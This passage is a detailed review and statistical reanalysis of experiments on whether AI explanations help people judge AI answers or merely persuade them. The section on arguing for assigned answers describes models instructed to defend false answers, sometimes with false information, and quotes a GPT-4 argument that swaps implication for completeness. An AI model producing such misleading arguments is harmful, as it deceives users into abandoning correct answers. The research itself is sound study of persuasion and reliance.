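| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% | 43.9% |
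| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% | 41.9% |

The accuracy figures come from the paper's statistical appendix and are consistent with the acceptance rates. The main tables give slightly different values for some groups.

There was no placebo group. This matters less for discrimination than for acceptance, since a placebo text written for another problem might make people accept more answers but could hardly help them tell which are right. A bigger weakness is that two-sided explanations could be twice as long as one-sided ones, so any difference might come from length.

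### Whether the explanations informed as well as persuaded

Palod and colleagues measured discrimination, people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It was at least 15 points in every group that saw an explanation, compared with 6.2 points in the group that saw only the answer. It was highest, by a small margin, with the full reasoning trace. These figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation improved discrimination.

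False trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, yet they also say that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it compared with that condition. They attribute the 47.3% to participants knowing too little to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one when they saw nothing else. If so, the explanations must have given participants some help in judging the answer.

The one-sided explanation did persuade people to accept more wrong answers, by 3.8 points, but it also raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points, so it appears to have both persuaded and informed. People who saw the two-sided explanation accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer, but more of the answers they accepted were right.

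One published two-sided explanation suggests that this format could be improved. R1 had solved the integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of ½, without identifying any in the solution. A reader who noticed that the objections were all hypothetical might take this as a sign that the answer was right, while a less careful reader might see only a list of problems.

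Differences between the groups may also have hidden some of the explanations' benefit. Before seeing the AI's answer or any explanation, participants said whether they already knew how to solve each problem, so the explanations can't have affected these ratings. The published percentages imply that the answer-only group claimed to know the answer immediately in 35 of 192 judgments, compared with 13 of 192 in the two-sided group and 13 of 200 in the one-sided group. Without those judgments, accuracy was 47% with the answer only, 57% with the one-sided explanation and 60% with the two-sided one.

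Ratings were a poor guide to these results. When asked whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer, participants said yes 83.0% of the time for one-sided explanations, 72.4% for two-sided ones, 64.0% for summaries and 56.5% for full traces. Full traces had the lowest rating but the highest discrimination. The two measures needn't agree, since the question was about understanding the AI rather than judging its answer, but a developer who chose by rating would have picked the one-sided explanation.

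Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they called helpful and 35.6% of the rest. They judged 55.8% of the answers in the first group correctly, compared with 66.7% in the second. Palod and colleagues infer that convincing explanations make people worse at spotting errors. But participants rated each trace after judging its answer, so those who had accepted the answer may have been more inclined to call the reasoning helpful.

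### How much could be chance

All of these differences are uncertain. The standard error of a discrimination score is roughly:

√[R(1 − R) ÷ number of right answers + W(1 − W) ÷ number of wrong answers]

The percentages for the answer-only and two-sided groups are consistent with 96 answers of each kind, which would mean 24 people, and those for the other groups are consistent with 100 answers of each kind. These counts give the following approximate intervals.

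| Comparison | Difference in discrimination (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided minus answer only | 9.8 | −9 to 29 |
| Two-sided minus answer only | 14.6 | −5 to 34 |
| Two-sided minus one-sided | 4.8 | −14 to 24 |

The one-sided explanation may therefore have added nothing, as Palod and colleagues claim, or it may have helped more than the two-sided one. Their figures contradict their conclusion but don't establish the opposite. The intervals are also calculated as if every judgment were independent. Since everyone saw the same four problems, two of which had wrong answers, about half of the evidence on wrong answers in each group comes from those two problems.

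Palod and colleagues also fitted regressions that adjusted for participants and problems. Two of their twelve comparisons on accuracy and acceptance were statistically significant. The odds of a correct judgment were lower when participants saw only the answer than when they saw the two-sided explanation (odds ratio 0.72, p = 0.032). The odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher with the one-sided explanation than with the two-sided one (odds ratio 1.73, p = 0.017).

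These two results are hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. The reported interval for the first odds ratio is 0.53 to 0.97, but the raw counts give about 0.50 to 1.11. Adjusting for repeated judgments normally widens an interval, yet here the adjusted interval is narrower. In the paper's direct comparison of the same two groups, accuracy differed by 7.3 percentage points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero.

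A larger experiment could settle the matter. With eight problems per person, it would need about 180 people per group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true difference in discrimination is 10 points, and about 700 per group if it is 5 points.

### How the AI's accuracy changes the ranking

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the acceptance rates are exact and stay the same whatever the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the accuracy formula gives:

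one-sided: 0.9 × 0.740 + 0.1 × 0.420 = 70.8%

two-sided: 0.9 × 0.677 + 0.1 × 0.531 = 66.2%

The one-sided explanation now leads to better decisions, although it led to worse ones when half of the answers were wrong. Its readers accept about 6.3 more of every 100 right answers than readers of the two-sided explanation, and about 11.1 more of every 100 wrong answers. The gain and the loss balance when the AI is right about 64% of the time.

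| Share of AI answers that are right | Answer only | One-sided | Two-sided | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53.1% | 58.0% | 60.4% | 50.0% |
| 64% | 55.2% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 70.8% | 66.2% | 90.0% |

The last column follows Guo and colleagues' recommendation to compare people with someone who ignores the individual cases and always makes the best single choice. Once the AI is right more than about 62% of the time, accepting every answer leads to more right decisions than reading either explanation. The one-sided explanation is better than the other only above that accuracy. A developer with a 90% accurate AI who cared only about the share of right decisions would do better to accept every answer than to rely on readers who reject a quarter or more of the right ones.

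At 90% AI accuracy, false trust would be 8.0% with the one-sided explanation and 7.1% with the two-sided one, so the two-sided explanation would still be better by this measure, though not by decision accuracy. Both figures are far below the 40.9% and 43.9% in the experiment, even though the readers' behaviour hasn't changed. Comparing false trust between studies therefore makes little sense unless the AI was equally accurate in both.

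In practice, acceptance rates would probably change. People who learned that an AI was usually right would accept more of its answers, and a better AI's remaining mistakes might be harder to spot. The 64% is also much less certain than it looks, because it depends on differences that could be due to chance. The calculation shows how a ranking can reverse, but a developer would need to run the experiment at the real accuracy to find out whether it does.

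The ranking can reverse again if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and wrongly accepting an answer is ten times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, as it might be for the claim about combining two medicines. If a wrong rejection counts as one unit of harm, the total per 100 answers would be 100 units for accepting everything, 90 for rejecting everything, about 81 with the one-sided explanation and about 76 with the two-sided one. The two-sided explanation would therefore be the best of the four options, and it would lead to less harm than the one-sided explanation whenever a wrong acceptance was more than about five times as bad as a wrong rejection.

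## What persuasive explanations do to people's decisions

Palod and colleagues compared different kinds of explanation, so their groups saw texts that differed in content and length as well as persuasiveness. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, aimed to vary persuasiveness itself. Half of their 320 online participants predicted whether secondary-school students would pass a course, using details such as study time, absences and earlier failures. The other half predicted whether people in US census records earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o supplied a prediction for each case and was right about 68% of the time for the students and 72% to 76% for the incomes.

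Each participant saw the prediction alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The researchers produced the three versions by changing only the final instruction in GPT-4o's prompt, for example by telling it to explain its prediction "using a persuasive style". The versions had similar average lengths and reading levels. Participants judged 20 cases each and learned the correct answer after every one.

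### Neutral, mild and extreme explanations

The researchers registered three predictions in advance, which stops people from picking whichever analysis gives a striking result. They expected more persuasive explanations to lower accuracy, make people follow the AI more often, and weaken the link between confidence and accuracy.

Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four groups (p = 0.44), and the type of explanation had no apparent effect on the link between confidence and accuracy. The type of explanation did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), but not in the predicted order. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The increase with mildly persuasive explanations was not significant, and people appeared to follow the AI less often again with the extreme ones.

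People followed a mostly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate, but the expected gain in accuracy was small. If the AI is right 70% of the time and an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong predictions by 5 points each, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5, or 2 points. With 80 people per type of explanation and 20 judgments each, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is at least 3 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large benefit or harm from persuasive wording, but it could easily have missed a small one.

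The remaining results come from exploratory analyses, so they are tentative. Acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones, which suggests that people with explanations were worse at telling the two apart. About 30% of participants who saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw either persuasive version. That difference was not significant, and with 20 cases per participant, one correct disagreement with the AI is enough to beat it.

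People also took much longer to respond after extreme explanations, although their times varied widely. The explanation appeared word by word, and the timer started only once it was complete, so these participants had already had time to study the case. Their slower responses are more striking because people who saw only the prediction did not have this extra time.

Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme explanations also contained exaggerated and manipulative language. This may have put readers off and made them hesitate, and a strong argument in a sober tone might have worked differently. The result is still relevant to how developers label texts. GPT-4o followed an instruction to be extremely persuasive, and text analysis confirmed that the style had changed, but the plain version influenced people's decisions more.

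### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

A reader can confirm the answer to a logic puzzle by following the reasoning, but no argument from study time and absences can establish whether a student passed. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that explanations had a large benefit on LSAT questions but did not help in two experiments on visual puzzles.

In one study, 27 master's students had to find the missing panel in grids of shapes. They first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 after the AI's answer, then rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

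These averages combine written explanations with heatmaps that highlighted parts of the image. No participant looked at a puzzle a third time without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from more time to think.

The other experiment divided 100 students into five groups and used ten puzzles, six of which the AI answered correctly. Students working alone got 24.6% right. The four groups that saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, with no significant differences among them. The table compares two of these groups with the four groups from the LSAT experiment, where the AI was also right on six of ten questions. "Corrected" means that the student rejected a wrong AI answer and chose the right one.

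| Task and what students saw with the AI's answer | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles, probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
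| LSAT, probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In an earlier abstract, Cohen, Feng and Bloch called their results a "Persuasion Paradox" and stated that explanations substantially suppressed people's ability to recover from AI errors on the visual puzzles. They are more cautious in the current paper because the differences in correction rates were not significant (p = 0.055). The comparison between explanations and probabilities is also uneven, because the two groups saw different mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet provided the answers that came with explanations, and a specialised puzzle-solving network provided those that came with probabilities.

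The LSAT benefit is much larger and harder to dismiss, though it comes from 20 students per group and only four wrong AI answers. The paper also gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for correction of errors, probably because one was copied by mistake. The researchers suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, while someone solving a visual puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes. They add that the experiments also used different models and kinds of explanation, so they can't isolate the cause.

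A larger study with similar questions found no benefit. In *Explaining Too Much*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave 559 people ten LSAT-style problems and showed them the AI's answer alone, the answer beside a summary of its reasoning, or the full reasoning trace followed by the answer. People who saw summaries did no better than those who saw only the answer, but they trusted the AI more and found it more pleasant to use. Full traces from a model with verbose reasoning lowered performance. All three groups substantially overestimated how well they had done.

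This seems to conflict with the experiment by Palod and colleagues, in which participants were best at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw full traces. Those participants saw the trace along with the answer and only had to judge whether the answer was right, which may be easier than solving a problem after reading pages of reasoning. The study by Fernandes and colleagues deserves more weight on whether reasoning helps people with LSAT problems in general, because it was preregistered and seven times as large. It does not rule out that a short explanation written for the reader helps more than a summary of the model's reasoning.

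### Prescriptions and funding decisions

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, separated the effect of explanations from that of advice more cleanly. They asked 257 medical students in China to choose a drug for each of 15 patients (3,855 decisions in all). For each patient, students divided 100 points among five drugs according to how likely each was to be the right choice. They then saw GPT-4o's recommendation, with or without its reasons, and divided the points again. The payment rule gave students the most money on average for reporting their true beliefs.

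GPT-4o was right for 73.4% of the full set of cases, while the students had scored 61.7% on similar questions without help. Accuracy here means the share of points a student put on the right drug. Explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when GPT-4o was right and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when GPT-4o was wrong.

The effect depended heavily on what students thought before they saw the advice.

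| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations made the most difference when the student and the AI disagreed, and they moved students towards the AI whether its advice was right or wrong. The net gain across all cases was 3.3 points. The size of this gain is uncertain because another version of the study, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports effects of +4.3 points for right advice and −4.6 for wrong advice, which would make the net gain about 1.9 points.

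Students who saw explanations averaged about 71% accuracy, compared with 68% for those who didn't. Deferring more to the AI, which prescribed better than the students, could account for the whole improvement, since a student who always put all 100 points on the AI's drug would have averaged 73.4%. The gain therefore does not mean that the explanations helped students judge individual cases.

Khanna and colleagues go further and argue that explanations impaired students' ability to tell good advice from bad. Part of their evidence is that explanations increased the size of students' revisions more for wrong advice than for right advice. But revision size is a poor measure of discernment, because students would have agreed with right advice more often to begin with and so had less to revise.

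Most of the students' excess trust in the AI was present even without explanations, which qualifies the claim that explanations create over-reliance. The researchers used how far students' estimates moved to calculate how accurate the students must have believed the AI to be. When the AI was right, students with explanations behaved as if it was 88.2% accurate, about 15 points too high. Students without explanations behaved as if it was 83.9% accurate.

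Half of the students saw the AI's two most likely drugs with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%, instead of a single recommendation. Explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by 6.6 points (standard error 2.4) with probabilities and by 3.1 points (standard error 2.1) without them. The researchers, who had expected the probabilities to protect students from misleading explanations, conclude that they made the harm worse, but the standard errors are too large to establish a difference. The result does show that stating the AI's uncertainty does not reliably protect people from misleading explanations.

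In a smaller medical trial, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 novice medical students, reporting the results in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

Explanations also failed to help experienced people screening funding applications. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs a competition for projects that address social problems. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the same recommendation with a written rationale.

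*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in a newer version of the study, recommendations alone improved decisions. Adding a rationale made evaluators follow the AI more often but eliminated the improvement. The rationales were especially persuasive when the AI recommended rejection, so evaluators rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. Evaluators also became less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong.

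"Wrong" here means that the AI disagreed with the expert panel, because nobody yet knows which projects will succeed. An evaluator who saw promise that the panel had missed would count as mistaken. The study is therefore better evidence that rationales change evaluators' decisions than that they lead a funder to choose worse projects.

### Arguing for an assigned answer

In all these experiments, the AI was defending its own answer. Researchers can measure persuasion more directly by assigning the model an answer, true or false, and telling it to argue for it. Palta and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, having it argue for right and wrong answers to common-sense questions.

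*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) gives an example of how such arguments can work. In it, the first sentence says that two boys throw pebbles from a dirt path into a body of water, which plainly implies the second, that two boys are throwing pebbles into a body of water. Told to defend the answer that the first neither implies nor contradicts the second, GPT-4 argued that the second sentence was accurate but "not a comprehensive summary" of the first. It thus replaced the question of implication with one of completeness, then confidently dismissed one of the alternative answers. Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones.

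*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to resist a persuader that keeps misleading them. University students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and was allowed to use false information. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it argued against the student's initial answer.

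In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, about which they had little confidence, the model persuaded 79% of them to switch. The rate was 95% when the model had answered the first four questions correctly and 61% when it had answered all four wrong. In a second experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and the rates were nearly the same, at 90% after four right answers and 89% after four wrong ones. The researchers conclude that people trust the assistant at first and lose that trust only when they learn it has been wrong.

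False arguments were at least as successful as true ones on the fifth question. In the first experiment, 82% of students switched when the model argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one, a difference that was not significant. Accuracy on this question fell from 51% before the conversation to 47% afterwards. The fall follows directly from the rates of persuasion:

change in accuracy = share who start wrong × success rate of true arguments − share who start right × success rate of false arguments

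Here that is 0.49 × 76 − 0.51 × 82, or about −5 points, which matches the observed fall to within rounding. The model changed most students' answers but left the group no more accurate, because about as many students switched from right answers to wrong ones as from wrong to right.

The same formula gives a different result for the first conversation, which was about a question the student had answered confidently. In the two experiments combined, true arguments succeeded 84% of the time and false ones 57%. If half of the students had started out right, accuracy would have risen from 50% to about 64%. This comparison was exploratory, but it makes sense that true arguments do better when people know enough about a question to notice the flaws in a false one.

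Even students who knew the answer could be persuaded, however. In a third experiment with 420 students, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The model always argued for the wrong answer, and it persuaded 42% of the students who talked with it. Other students saw only a message stating that the wrong answer was correct, and 17% of them switched.

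The bare message serves as an answer-only control, so the other 25 points, all of them harmful, come from the conversation. In a conversation, the model can respond to objections. Jones and colleagues did not test a fixed written explanation, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the arguments and how much from the exchange.

### Why the results differ

The pattern depends partly on whether readers can check the reasoning. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how a language model's explanations affected the diagnosis of skin conditions. The explanations made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Experienced primary-care doctors benefited in both cases, presumably because they could use what was true in the explanation without accepting the diagnosis.

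Expertise offers less protection when an explanation supports a wrong answer with accurate details. In *Fool Me Once* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students examined chest X-rays with an AI's help. They did better when the AI's diagnosis and explanation were both right or both wrong. A correct explanation misled them into accepting a wrong diagnosis, and an explanation full of errors hurt their performance when the diagnosis was right. A reader therefore needs to check both whether an explanation is accurate and whether it supports the conclusion.

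People may also fail to check reasoning that they could follow. Participants in *To Rely or Not to Rely* (2024) got 36.0% of LSAT questions right alone and 46.1% after seeing a language model's response. They would have got 62.1% right if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's. They missed most of that improvement even though the questions contained everything they needed. Feedback can partly make up for this, as it did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but people who consult an AI often never learn whether its answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read a model's explanations tend to overestimate its accuracy.

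Whether following the AI more improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. With the main estimates from the medical students, explanations improve average accuracy when the AI is right more than about 44% of the time, the point at which the gain from right advice equals the loss from wrong advice. The figures in the other version of the study raise this threshold to about 52%. Both thresholds hold only if the effects stay the same at other levels of AI accuracy.

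An AI's overall accuracy can be a misleading guide to whether persuasive explanations help, because persuasion changes a decision only when the reader would otherwise have disagreed with the AI. Suppose a reader and an AI each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They disagree on 32% of the questions, and the AI is right on half of those, so an explanation that persuades the reader equally well in every case doesn't improve the reader's accuracy on average. On the visual puzzles, by contrast, unaided students were right only about a quarter of the time and the AI 60% of the time, so in most disagreements the student was better off accepting the AI's answer.

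Published results also differ because researchers compare explanations with different baselines. The explanations for the visual puzzles would have appeared to more than double accuracy if the only baseline had been students working alone, but nearly all of the improvement came from the AI's answer.

An earlier analysis of the MIT Solve study reported that both groups with AI help did better than evaluators working alone. If that were the only comparison, the study would also look like a success for explanations.

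The choice of comparison also matters for one of the most favourable results, from *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Language models predicted how much one member of an online network trusts another, based on the ratings members had given each other. Twenty volunteers answered 12 such questions with and without the model's explanations. The explanations improved their accuracy by 28.97% and their confidence by 24.73%, and the researchers conclude that the explanations help people make accurate decisions.

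That may be true, since a person would struggle to trace chains of ratings through a network, and an explanation that lays out the steps could make those chains easy to verify. But such an explanation normally ends with the prediction, so volunteers who saw one probably also saw the AI's answer, which may account for much of the improvement.
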